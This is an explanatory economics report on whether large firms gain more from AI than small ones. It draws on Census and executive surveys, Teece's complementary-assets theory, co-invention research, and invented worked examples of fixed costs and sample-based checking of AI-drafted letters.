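# Why large organizations gain more from AI than small ones: the evidence

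## The question and the terms it needs

Organizations of every size can now buy artificial intelligence (AI) as a monthly subscription, but large ones may gain more from it than small ones. Economists, statistical offices and regulators want to know whether they do, and why, because the answer bears on which firms will dominate their industries and who can afford to use AI safely.

If two accounting firms, one with 12 people and one with 5,000, use the same AI system to draft tax letters to clients, the drafts will at first be equally good at both, but someone has to check each one before it is sent. At the small firm, a partner does the checking and loses time that could be billed to a client. The large firm can run the system on the cases behind 500 old letters from its archive and learn which kinds of question the system gets wrong, so its reviewers know what to check most carefully.

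The drafts also need the clients' figures. The small firm keeps these in one off-the-shelf software package and some folders, so an office assistant can paste them into the system. The large firm has to connect the system to a dozen databases, some of them decades old, and get its security team to approve the connection. Both firms also have to find out whether they can legally put clients' tax records into the system. The large firm asks its legal department, while the small firm either goes without legal advice or pays a lawyer by the hour.

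Connecting the databases is a much bigger job for the large firm, but that firm also sends far more letters and can spread the cost of all this preparation over them. One explanation for a size gap is that an organization gains from AI only when it combines it with other things, many of which cost about the same for ten letters as for ten thousand. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has suggested that large enterprises might use AI more for similar reasons, namely the complexity of putting it in place, economies of scale, and cost. Alternatively, large firms may have more of the work that AI does well, have better managers, or cluster in industries where AI is useful to firms of any size.

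### Four gaps

Claims that large organizations "gain more" from AI often conflate four gaps between large and small organizations: adoption, depth of use, gain per adopter, and subsequent share of industry sales. A gap in one does not imply a gap in the next.

Surveys usually measure adoption as a yes or no, and a large firm is more likely to count as a yes because it has more workers who might use AI. Suppose every worker in both accounting firms has a 2 percent chance of using AI in a given fortnight, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one person uses it is about 22 percent at the 12-person firm and nearly 100 percent at the 5,000-person firm. A survey that counts any use by anyone would show a large gap in adoption between the firms, even though their workers are equally likely to use AI. Allen (2026) raises the same concern about real surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption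 in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, because larger firms are more likely to meet the threshold for a yes, while the relative effect on their business may be smaller.

Depth of use needs to be measured separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes use by the firm as a whole, use across its business functions (such as marketing or accounts) and use in workers' individual tasks. These can differ, since workers sometimes use AI at a firm that has not formally adopted it. Spending is another measure of depth, but an imprecise one. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes a survey of US finance chiefs in which "AI investment" ranges from a ChatGPT subscription to systems that a firm develops for itself.

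Even deep use may bring little gain. If the accounting firm can send letters only as fast as a partner can sign them, faster drafting just leaves more letters waiting for a signature. The comparison between firms also depends on whether gains are measured in dollars or relative to size. With revenue of $200,000 per worker, a 5 percent rise is worth $120,000 a year to the 12-person firm, while a 1 percent rise is worth $10 million to the firm of 5,000. Most of the dispute is about gains relative to size, because almost anything that helps a large firm at all will give it the larger gain in dollars.

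The last gap concerns concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of an industry's sales. Concentration can rise even when small firms that adopt AI gain more than large ones. For example, an industry might have one large firm selling $100 million a year and ten small firms selling $10 million each. The large firm adopts AI and its sales grow by 5 percent. One small firm adopts it and grows by 20 percent, while the other nine don't adopt it and their sales stay the same. The large firm's share of the industry still rises from 50 to 50.7 percent, because most small firms never adopted AI.

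### What the subscription leaves out

In this report, a complementary asset is something an organization needs, besides the AI itself, to gain from AI. The term is best known from the economist David Teece, who asked in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) why firms that invent something often earn so little from it while customers and imitators do well. Teece argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of certain complementary assets instead of to its developers. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out the same framework and treats these assets as one of three building blocks. Another is the "regime of appropriability", the conditions that govern how much of the profit an innovator can keep, such as the nature of the technology and the strength of legal protection.

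Teece's reasoning about firms that sell inventions carries over fairly well to the accounting firms, which buy them. A competitor can take out the same AI subscription right away, so a lasting advantage has to come from something the competitor cannot get as quickly.

Four such assets come up repeatedly. The first is staff for verification, which means checking AI output, by people or by tools, before anyone relies on it. The second is local evaluation, which means testing the system on the organization's own cases before and during use, as the large accounting firm did with five hundred old letters. The third is integration, which means connecting AI to the organization's software and records and changing the jobs around it. The fourth is data that is both plentiful and usable, since ten years of client letters are of little use as scans that nobody has indexed.

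Compliance capacity is the staff, advice and records an organization needs to meet its legal duties. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, imposes one small duty of this kind. As amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act requires organizations that supply AI systems or use them at work to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the skill and knowledge to use such systems sensibly. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy, but somebody at the 12-person firm still has to know that the duty exists, decide what would satisfy it and make time for it.

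How much more large firms gain depends in large part on whether small firms can rent these assets. If the seller of the subscription also supplies connections to common accounting software, a tested checking tool and a sound contract, a small firm does not need its own. But nobody can sell checking ready-made if it depends on knowing the firm's clients.

The AI Act divides responsibility between the seller and the user of an AI system. According to the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the subscription is the provider, and both accounting firms are deployers. If the large firm commissions a system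 and runs it under its own name, it also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties.

### Terms for measuring the gain

A fixed cost stays about the same however much an organization uses the AI. If a lawyer charges $6,000 to review the subscription contract, that comes to $500 per worker at the 12-person firm and $1.20 at the 5,000-person firm. Economists build their formal argument that larger organizations have an advantage on this calculation.

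Labor productivity is output or revenue per worker. The 12-person firm, with revenue of $2.4 million, has labor productivity of $200,000. If AI helps the same 12 people bring in $2.52 million, labor productivity rises by 5 percent. It would rise by 9 percent if the firm instead dismissed one person and kept its revenue flat. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) measure labor productivity as revenue per employee in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They point out that a rise can reflect better efficiency, better products, or changes in markups, the margin between price and cost. They also distinguish the gains that executives perceive from the gains that revenue and headcount imply, and a study of AI's benefits may report either.

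An employment-weighted adoption rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. The weighting matters because a small share of firms employs most workers. By Allen's figures, 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no other firm did, the unweighted adoption rate would be 0.9 percent and the employment-weighted rate would be 56 percent. Neither rate would measure how many people use AI, since the weighted rate counts every worker at a firm that uses it, whether or not they use it themselves.

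Selection is the problem that firms which choose AI may already differ from those that do not. If an accounting firm that subscribes to AI also has an energetic new managing partner, its later growth may owe more to the partner than to the AI. Selection can also work differently at each size. Where most large firms adopt AI and few small ones do, the small adopters are likely to be unusually keen, and comparing them with ordinary large adopters could overstate AI's effect in small firms.

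### Small, large and young

No single cutoff separates small firms from large ones. Baslandze and colleagues call a firm large if it has at least 500 workers. European statistics mostly use a much lower cutoff. INE, Spain's statistical office, groups firms in its figures on AI use into those with 10 to 49 workers, 50 to 249, and 250 or more. The European Commission's *SME definition*, which determines which firms count as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) for EU support programs, sets ceilings of 10 staff for a micro firm, 50 for a small one and 250 for a medium-sized one, along with limits on turnover or balance sheet. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the SME limits. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), a guide from the trade association ACT, gives the ceiling for these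 firms as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover.

A firm with 300 workers is therefore small in the American survey of finance chiefs, large in Spanish statistics, and possibly a small mid-cap under EU law. American and European findings about "small firms" may describe almost entirely different firms.

Ownership also makes firm size harder to measure. Most statistics count only an enterprise's own staff, so a 40-person subsidiary of a multinational counts as small even though it may use its parent's lawyers, software and data. Papadopoulos, Rikama and colleagues, in *Statistics on small and medium-sized enterprises*, linked business registers for 2015. Across eleven EU countries, only 6.4 percent of enterprises with fewer than 250 workers belonged to a group of companies, but they brought in 52.4 percent of the turnover of all enterprises below that limit. If subsidiaries with large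 parents use AI the way their parents do, figures that class them as small will understate the gap between independent small firms and large ones. Surveys that count workplaces instead of firms have a similar problem, because a shop with 15 staff may belong to a national chain.

Size is also different from age. New firms tend to be small, but many small firms are old, and young and old firms face different problems with AI. A two-year-old firm of 12 people may have kept all its records online from the start, while a forty-year-old firm of the same size may have a basement full of paper and settled habits. Confusing size with age has misled economists before. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) examined the popular belief that small businesses create most new jobs in the United States. Smaller firms did grow faster on average, but among firms of the same age, size had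 no systematic relationship with growth. The overall pattern came from start-ups, nearly all of which begin small. Allen names firm age as one of several variables that confound the link between size and AI adoption, and readers can rarely separate age from size using published survey tables.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show who reports using AI, what they use it for, and what keeps others from using it, but the results depend on who is sampled and how the questions are worded. The US Census Bureau's business survey samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, so it excludes self-employed people who work alone. Bonney and colleagues report that around 10 percent responded when the survey recently included a set of detailed AI questions. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from the St. Louis Fed, notes that the corresponding EU survey excludes firms with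 fewer than 10 employees. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped without a matching surge in actual use. Comparisons between large and small firms are therefore most reliable within a single survey that uses the same wording.

Usage logs and payment records capture what organizations do rather than what people remember, and they suit questions about depth. However, each covers only one company's customers, and a worker's free personal account may not appear in them at all. They also record use and spending, which are costs to the firm, so measuring the benefit requires other data.

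Statistical studies compare the productivity of AI adopters and non-adopters over time and can test whether the gap widens with firm size. Selection is a persistent weakness of these studies because researchers can adjust only for recorded differences between the two groups. Randomized experiments address this by randomly assigning firms to receive AI or help in using it. They provide the best evidence on cause, but an experiment confined to small firms cannot show whether large ones would have gained more.

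Detailed studies of hospitals, banks and law firms can show what verification takes in practice and what happens without it, but they provide little evidence of how common those arrangements are. Research on data can show how much each additional batch of records improves results, and so whether a firm with a hundred times the data has a large or small advantage. Privacy law allows something close to an experiment on compliance, because a new law takes effect on a known date and researchers can compare how firms of different sizes fare before and after. Applying the results to AI law is an inference, and cost estimates made before a law applies are forecasts.

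Industry sales figures can show that concentration is rising, but they can't show on their own whether AI caused it. Economic models derive what would happen to concentration if certain assumptions held. On safety, records of incidents, court cases and insurance terms can show what failures cost and who pays. However, a large firm's failure is more likely to reach a newspaper or a court than a small firm's, so these records will overrepresent large firms' failures.

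## Theory: costs that do not shrink with the organization

The theory that large organizations gain more from AI assumes that much of what a firm has to add to an AI subscription is a fixed cost, which is smaller per worker in a larger firm. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there are good arguments for and against the assumption.

### A break-even size

In this invented example, AI is worth $1,000 per worker a year to a firm, and licences cost $360 per worker. Integration and checking cost $60,000 a year, whatever the firm's size. The firm gains $640 per worker after paying for licences, so it needs about 94 workers ($60,000 divided by $640) to break even. A firm of 20 workers loses $47,200 a year, and a firm of 2,000 gains $1.22 million.

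Now suppose a vendor offers to do the integration and checking for $100 per worker.

| Yearly result | 20 workers | 2,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AI after licences | $12,800 | $1,280,000 |
| Net gain if the firm does its own integration and checking | −$47,200 (−$2,360 per worker) | $1,220,000 ($610 per worker) |
| Net gain if the firm pays the vendor | $10,800 ($540 per worker) | $1,080,000 ($540 per worker) |

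Buying from the vendor turns the small firm's loss into a gain of $10,800. The large firm would decline the offer, because it would pay $200,000 for something it can do itself for $60,000. If each firm chooses its cheaper option, the gap between them falls from $2,970 per worker to $70.

If C(n) is the cost of integration and checking at a firm with n workers, the net gain per worker is $640 − C(n)/n. Larger firms gain more per worker even if this cost is not fixed, as long as it grows more slowly than the workforce. If it grows in proportion to the workforce, size makes no difference, and if it grows faster, small firms do better. Most of the theoretical dispute is about how fast C(n) grows.

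Firms that buy AI instead of building it avoid one very large fixed cost. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes firms as choosing between paying the high fixed costs of training a model and assembling data for it, and waiting until general-purpose systems are accurate enough. If a firm waits and then subscribes, the provider bears the cost of training, but the firm still has to fit the system to its own work.

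### What a firm can rent

Whether a vendor can supply the rest for $100 per worker depends on what kind of asset it is. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sorts complementary assets by how closely they depend on the innovation. Generic assets, like the ordinary equipment in a running-shoe factory, need no tailoring. Dependence is one-way for specialized assets and mutual for cospecialized ones. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed its own repair facilities, which in turn needed the engine. A firm can safely rent generic assets because it can find another supplier if one fails to deliver. Renting the other kinds is riskier because someone has to invest in an asset that loses its value if the deal falls through.

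The standard illustration is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a sophisticated machine, and EMI had neither the staff to provide these nor an easy way to contract for them. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and EMI had lost the lead by 1978. The collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover the next year. Teece argues that large firms more often have the specialized assets already when a new product arrives, while small firms have to build them or find partners.

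For the accounting firms, a connection to a popular bookkeeping package is a generic asset that a vendor can build once for thousands of customers, while knowing why one client's family trust files its accounts late is specialized. The comparison with EMI is limited, because EMI had to support hospitals all over the country and an accounting firm has to support only itself. Markets can also produce complementary assets with little prompting. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer, and by its own estimate outsiders were selling at least 3,000 compatible hardware and software products by mid-1983. IBM did not own those products and had not signed contracts for them.

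### Co-invention

Even when the market offers many products, users still have to work out how to make a general technology useful for their own case. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) called this work co-invention in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*. An accounting firm can buy an AI subscription in minutes, but it then has to decide which letters the system should draft, from which records, and who signs them. In an interview with Stanford News, Bresnahan compared computers with electric motors. Factories had run on one big steam-driven power source in the middle of the building. They benefited from electricity when they placed small motors around the floor and rearranged the work into a logical sequence. Bresnahan expected offices to take longer because they differ from one another more than factories do.

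*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) gives a recent AI example. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG connected an AI assistant from the software company SAP to KPMG's records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Much of the work was deciding which of three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. SAP sells the same assistant to anyone, but a small consultancy would have no such archive to connect it to.

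The original evidence on co-invention is less favorable to large organizations. Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American computing sites, close to 60 percent of all those running mainframes in 1989, as networks of smaller computers became a serious alternative. Sites that mostly did scientific calculation switched to these networks first, and sites with complicated, custom-built systems serving many users at once switched last. The expected wait before switching differed by more than 25 percent between the extremes. Banks, insurers and local governments were among the slowest, even though Bresnahan and Greenstein thought the slow movers had the most to gain in the long run.

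Co-invention was costly, but its cost rose with complexity, and large organizations tend to be complex. A site's size, measured by the number and power of its mainframes, had no clear effect on when it switched. That result can't settle much about small firms, because the sample consisted mainly of data centers at large corporations and similar non-profit bodies, so the comparison is between large organizations and very large ones. The study also measured how soon sites switched, not how much they gained.

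Vendors may be able to close part of the gap. Difficult switches became rarer between 1989 and 1994, as better tools came onto the market and programmers learned the new systems. Bresnahan and Greenstein also argued that vendors can build a business by helping users with co-invention, as IBM had done to gain its strong position in mainframes. But they found that ready-made tools did little to lower the cost of the most unusual applications.

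### Paying first and gaining later

Co-invention takes time, and firms pay for it before they benefit. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this distorts productivity statistics. When firms adopt a general purpose technology (one that spreads through the whole economy and keeps improving, such as electricity or computing), they spend heavily on training, new procedures and software fixes. Statisticians count the wages for this work as an input but don't count the resulting know-how as an output, so they understate productivity. Later, the know-how helps produce things they do count, and they overstate productivity. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises, roughly in a J shape.

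The error in official productivity figures can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred the value of the hidden know-how from stock prices, reasoning that investors pay for it even when it does not appear on a balance sheet. After adjusting for know-how related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. They judged AI's effects at the time to be "small but growing".

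A J-curve in national statistics is a measurement error, but a firm's own accounts can show a real loss before a gain. Suppose the $60,000 in the invented example is a single payment at the start instead of a yearly cost. A firm of 50 loses $28,000 in the first year and gains $32,000 in every year after that. Anyone who studied it after twelve months would call the project a failure. A firm of 20 needs nearly five years to recover the payment, by which time it may have replaced the AI system and had to pay for integration again. A firm of 2,000 never has a losing year. A small firm may therefore need savings or a lender willing to wait, even for an AI project that would eventually pay for itself.

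The J-curve model assumes constant returns to scale, so a firm that doubles all its inputs, including its know-how, doubles its output. The model therefore doesn't itself imply that large firms do better. The link to size comes from a separate observation that intangible assets tend to have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take from the economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake. For example, a procedure for checking AI letters costs about as much to write for ten reviewers as for a thousand. Age may matter as well as size, since *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) found short-run losses concentrated among older manufacturers.

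### Why checking can get cheaper with volume

The cost of checking every AI-drafted letter rises in step with the number of letters, but a firm may be content to check a random sample. Suppose it wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its letters are wrong. If it finds no errors in the sample, the number of letters it has to check hardly depends on the total.

| Letters in total | Letters to check, with no errors found | Share checked |
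|---|---|---|
| 300 | 189 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 284 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 298 | 0.1% |

If exactly 1 percent of the 300 letters are wrong, there are three bad letters, and the firm needs a sample big enough that it would miss all three less than 5 percent of the time. If it checks 189 letters, the chance that all three are among the 111 unchecked ones is (111/300) × (110/299) × (109/298), or just under 5 percent. In a very large pile with 1 percent wrong, each letter the firm picks has a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance of finding no bad letters therefore falls to 5 percent after about 298 letters (0.99^298), and the required sample barely changes if the pile is even bigger.

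If checking a letter takes ten minutes, the firm with 300 letters spends about 32 hours on checking, or about six minutes per letter sent. The firm with 300,000 letters spends about 50 hours, or about 0.6 seconds per letter sent.

This calculation assumes that the sample is random, so reviewers can't just take the letters on top of the pile. It also assumes that the system stays the same, so a firm should draw a new sample after the provider updates the model. Finally, the sample must contain no errors, and a system that meets the 1 percent target can still fail that test. If a system gets one letter in 200 wrong, a sample of 298 from a large pile will turn up at least one error about 78 percent of the time. A firm that wants to allow for one error in its sample has to check about 473 letters.

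The most important assumption is that all the letters are instances of one task. If the 300,000 letters were 1,000 different kinds, with 300 of each, and the firm wanted the same assurance about every kind, it would have to check 189,000 of them, or 63 percent, the same share as the small firm. The saving comes from repeating a task many times, not from having many workers. A 12-person firm that handles only one type of tax return may repeat its task more often than any single team in a large general practice.

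Sampling also doesn't catch errors in the letters nobody checked. With an error rate just under 1 percent, almost 3,000 of the 300,000 letters could be wrong. That may be tolerable for appointment reminders but not for drug doses or court filings. Where one error can do serious harm, someone has to check every output. The cost of checking then rises in proportion to output, and the large firm loses this advantage.

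*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats verification as the main limit on AI's value. In its model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. The paper concludes that a firm deploying more AI has more reason to invest in verification, because it has more to lose from unchecked errors. This conclusion relies on the assumption that the share of output a firm can verify depends on its total verification budget, not its budget per output. In the model, the same money therefore covers the same share of a small or a large deployment. That is nearly true when a firm checks a sample of its outputs, but wrong when every output needs its own check.

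An organization of any size could have a second AI system do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the second may approve the first one's errors, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes.

A vendor could also pool the checking. If 1,000 small firms each used the same system to draft 300 letters of the same kind, the vendor could check 298 letters for all of them, fewer than one per firm. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that this won't work for high-stakes documents, because a reviewer needs to know the particular case, AI fails in ways that a contract can't list in advance, and every document needs its own check. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) likewise proposes that cheap connections between systems will do less to encourage firms to combine outside components when the output is costly to verify. It adds that this obstacle should weaken as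 evaluation tools improve, if lack of tools is what makes verification hard. Both papers argue these points without measuring them. Pooling looks more promising for routine letters than for advice that depends on a client's history.

### The case for small firms

The argument so far favors large firms because we have assumed that C(n), the cost of integration and checking, grows slowly or not at all. But there are good reasons to think it can grow faster than the workforce.

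Old systems are the most obvious source of such costs. The large accounting firm's dozen databases form 66 pairs that might have to exchange data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that integration and checking cost the 20-person firm $3,000 a year and the 2,000-person firm $600,000. After licences and these costs, the small firm gains $490 per worker and the large one $340. The order has reversed only because we no longer assume that the cost is fixed.

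Approval also takes longer in a large firm. The owner of a small firm can quickly decide to try an AI system, while a large firm may need sign-off from its security, legal and purchasing departments. If approval takes six months, the large firm in the example loses half of the first year's gain, or $640,000 before integration costs.

The sampling calculation allowed ten minutes per letter for everyone, but an owner who has dealt with the same clients for 15 years may spot a wrong figure in one minute, without opening a file. At that speed, the owner can read all 300 letters in five hours. The large firm's reviewers need 50 hours to read their sample of 298, which leaves more than 299,000 letters unread. If good checking depends on knowing the case, as *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* argues, some small firms already have this knowledge, while large firms have to build it.

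Small firms may also get more out of the AI itself. A large firm has lawyers, programmers and marketing staff, so AI mostly makes them faster. A small firm often has none of these, so its alternative to a mediocre AI-written contract may be one copied from the internet. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) hypothesizes that if generative AI can stand in for costly specialists, new businesses become viable at a smaller size, and the number of small new firms should rise relative to large ones. Catalini and colleagues go further, suggesting that a firm might shrink to a single director in charge of many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

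This argument is weakest on verification. A firm that has never employed a lawyer may not notice when AI gives it bad legal advice, such as overlooking a ruinous clause in a lease. So the gain from replacing missing specialists should be largest where a layperson can tell good work from bad, as with a product photo or a simple website. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to pay for a guarantee that work is right, and a small firm has less money to back one.

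*The Headless Firm* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt the large firm's advantage. AI lowers the cost of coordinating work inside a firm, which helps firms grow, but it also lowers the cost of buying work from outside, which helps small firms that rely on suppliers. The paper argues that the second effect is stronger in fast-changing fields, partly because providers improve their general models faster than any single firm can customize its own, so tools built in-house soon lose their value. In stable fields, large, integrated firms have the advantage.

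Cheaper expertise could also hurt some small firms. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) examines which legal work clients will start doing for themselves as expertise gets cheaper. With AI, the 12-person accounting firm may save a lawyer's fee, but it may also lose clients who start doing their own tax work.

Supporters of large firms argue that AI could reduce the burden of bureaucracy. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), output per worker first rises with size as people divide up the work, then falls as coordinating them becomes harder. AI agents could share what they know almost instantly and have no careers of their own to protect. If they make coordination easy enough, output per worker could keep rising with size, although the paper treats this as an open empirical question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) similarly describes a natural tendency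 towards concentration if firms that deploy agents have falling marginal costs. But these arguments apply to firms that have already reorganized around AI agents, and a large firm with a dozen old databases would have to deal with those first.

### Predictions that separate the two views

Selection makes it hard to test either theory on firms that chose to adopt AI. With the original example's fixed cost of $60,000 a year, a firm of 20 breaks even only if AI is worth $3,360 per worker, while a firm of 2,000 breaks even at $390. If firms know roughly what AI is worth to them, a study of adopters could find larger gains at small firms because fixed costs had kept out the small firms that would have gained less. A fairer test would give AI at random to firms of different sizes and subtract the cost of integration and checking from the benefits. The fixed-cost theory predicts that net gains per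 worker would rise with firm size, and the small-firm theory predicts that they would stay flat or fall.

The two views also imply different outcomes when a good packaged product arrives. If fixed costs hold small firms back, adoption and net gains should jump among small firms once a vendor takes over integration and checking, and large firms should barely react. If instead old systems and slow approvals hold large firms back, the same package should do little to change the gap between them. A package should help least with work where the reviewer has to know the client.

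Another test is whether large firms' advantage grows as firms integrate AI more deeply. If the fixed-cost theory is right, large firms should gain only slightly more than small ones from a chat subscription, which needs little integration, but much more from systems connected to a firm's records. Under the small-firm theory, large firms should instead fall further behind as they try to connect more of their old systems. The fixed-cost theory also implies that large firms should benefit most from connected systems on high-volume, uniform tasks that they can check by sampling, and lose their advantage where someone must approve every output.

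Finally, researchers could compare firms of the same size whose systems differ in age and complexity. If a 2,000-person firm founded ten years ago gains much more from AI than a 2,000-person firm with 40 years of accumulated software, then the small-firm theory is right that old, complex systems reduce the gains. It could still be wrong about size, because the old firm might gain more per worker than a 20-person firm with software just as old.

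## Surveys: who adopts AI and what holds the rest back

Surveys can show how much AI adoption rises with firm size, how much firms spend on AI, and why some don't adopt it, but the firms in them aren't randomly assigned to use AI. In the United States, firms with 250 or more workers are almost twice as likely as very small ones to report using AI, but nearly all of that increase occurs above 50 workers.

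### American firms by size

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six rounds up to early October 2026 for each size of firm.

| Workers | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
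| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Combining six survey rounds gives steadier figures than using one, because few large firms respond in any single round. According to Allen, the Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, and only 2.2 percent, or about 440, came from firms with 250 or more workers.

Fixed costs could explain why AI use rises with firm size above 50 workers, but not why it stays flat below that. A firm of 30 can spread a fixed cost over ten times as many workers as a firm of three, yet the two are about equally likely to use AI. Perhaps firms this small mostly buy subscriptions and integrate nothing, so they have little fixed cost to spread. Age may matter too, since very small firms are often young and Allen notes that young firms are active users of AI.

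The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 workers but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20 percent of firms with one to four workers used AI during that period, but by October the average for that group had passed 23 percent.

The national rate also suggests that AI adoption among small firms has started rising again. The rate rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Firms with 50 or more workers make up only 5 percent of all firms, so they could not have produced the 7.3-point rise on their own.

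Later figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones. The Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" in its October 19 round, with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers were "do not know", up from the 10 or 11 percent that Allen gives for late 2025. No one has shown that the new name caused the rise.

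### Why the rates range from 18 to 78 percent

Allen's Federal Reserve note compares three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed senior executives and estimated that 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms using AI. Payment records show that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

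Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because of who gets counted. Firms with 250 or more workers supply 27.4 percent of the responses in the Atlanta survey, against 2.2 percent in the Census survey, and the Atlanta estimate is also weighted by employment. But weighting can't explain most of the gap. Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results by employment for roughly the same months and got 32 percent, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

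Some of Allen's other suggestions must therefore matter a good deal. Firms that had answered the Census Bureau's older, narrower question about producing goods or services may still have had substantial uses in mind. Executives may know about AI use that the person filling in a Census form is unaware of, and they may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

Question wording can also change the apparent effect of size. In September 2025, under the narrow question, Willison's averages ranged from about 7 percent in the smallest size class to about 13 percent in the largest. A year later, under the broad question, they ranged from 21 to 41 percent. The gap more than tripled in percentage points, but the highest rate was still about twice the lowest. Allen found a stronger link between size and adoption as soon as the question changed, so growth in AI use cannot fully explain the difference.

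The gap between large and small firms is far narrower than it would be if large firms answered yes more often only because they have more workers who might use AI. If a firm says yes whenever at least one worker uses AI, and workers decide independently, each worker must have an 8.5 percent chance of using it for 23.3 percent of three-person firms to say yes. At that rate, 65 percent of 12-person firms and nearly all 250-person firms would say yes, but the actual figures are about 22 and 41 percent.

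Workers at the same firm influence one another, so the true result is less extreme, but people who answer for large firms evidently do not count every use by every worker. Some won't know that workers are using AI, and others may say yes only if the firm itself has adopted a system. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that used it in a business function. Nobody can say whether the Census survey exaggerates or understates the size gap without knowing which uses each respondent counts.

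### How much adopters use it

According to the two rates from Bonney and colleagues, adopters make up 18 percent of firms and employ 32 percent of workers, so the average adopter has about 2.1 times as many workers as the average non-adopter.

The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Counting functions also favors large firms, because a three-person firm may have no human resources or research function in which to use AI.

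Bonney and colleagues found that firms tended to perform better commercially when they used AI in more business functions, used it for a wider range of workers' tasks, or made more operational investments. The Census questions on operations cover training, changes to workflow and new technology, so the last result is consistent with AI helping firms only when they also make such changes. However, a thriving firm can more easily afford both AI and training, and the data cover a single period of about three months, so they can't show whether AI use or better performance came first.

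### What finance chiefs spend and expect

Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 financial executives about AI in late 2025. Small firms (fewer than 500 workers) planned to spend more per worker than large ones but expected a smaller rise in labor productivity.

| Plans and expectations for 2026 | Under 500 workers | 500 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI spending | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median AI spending per employee | $357 | $258 |
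| Share of spending on subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Effect of AI on revenue | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Effect of AI on employment | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied rise in labor productivity | 1.62% | 2.41% |

Fixed costs would produce this pattern because a small firm spreads them over fewer workers. A small firm that has too little money left for integration after paying these costs would gain less from the same subscription. Large firms do spend a larger share of their money on hardware and on developing their own software.

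The spending figures are a weak test, though, because a very small fixed cost could produce them. Dividing the median budget by the median spending per worker gives about 35 workers for the small firm ($12,500 divided by $357) and about 1,160 for the large one. These sizes are rough, since the firm with the median budget may not be the one with the median spending per worker. A fixed cost of about $3,600 a year plus $255 per worker would give almost exactly the reported budgets at both firms. So would a 28 percent volume discount for the large firm, with no fixed cost. The large fixed costs in the theory are mainly staff time for integration and checking, much of which an AI budget probably leaves out.

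Large firms expect a larger productivity gain from AI than small firms do, and nearly all of the 0.79-point difference comes from employment. Executives in both groups expect AI to raise revenue by almost the same percentage, but large firms expect to cut staff, which raises revenue per worker, while small firms expect to add a few people. The revenue and employment figures don't exactly reproduce the implied productivity gains, but they give the same difference between the groups.

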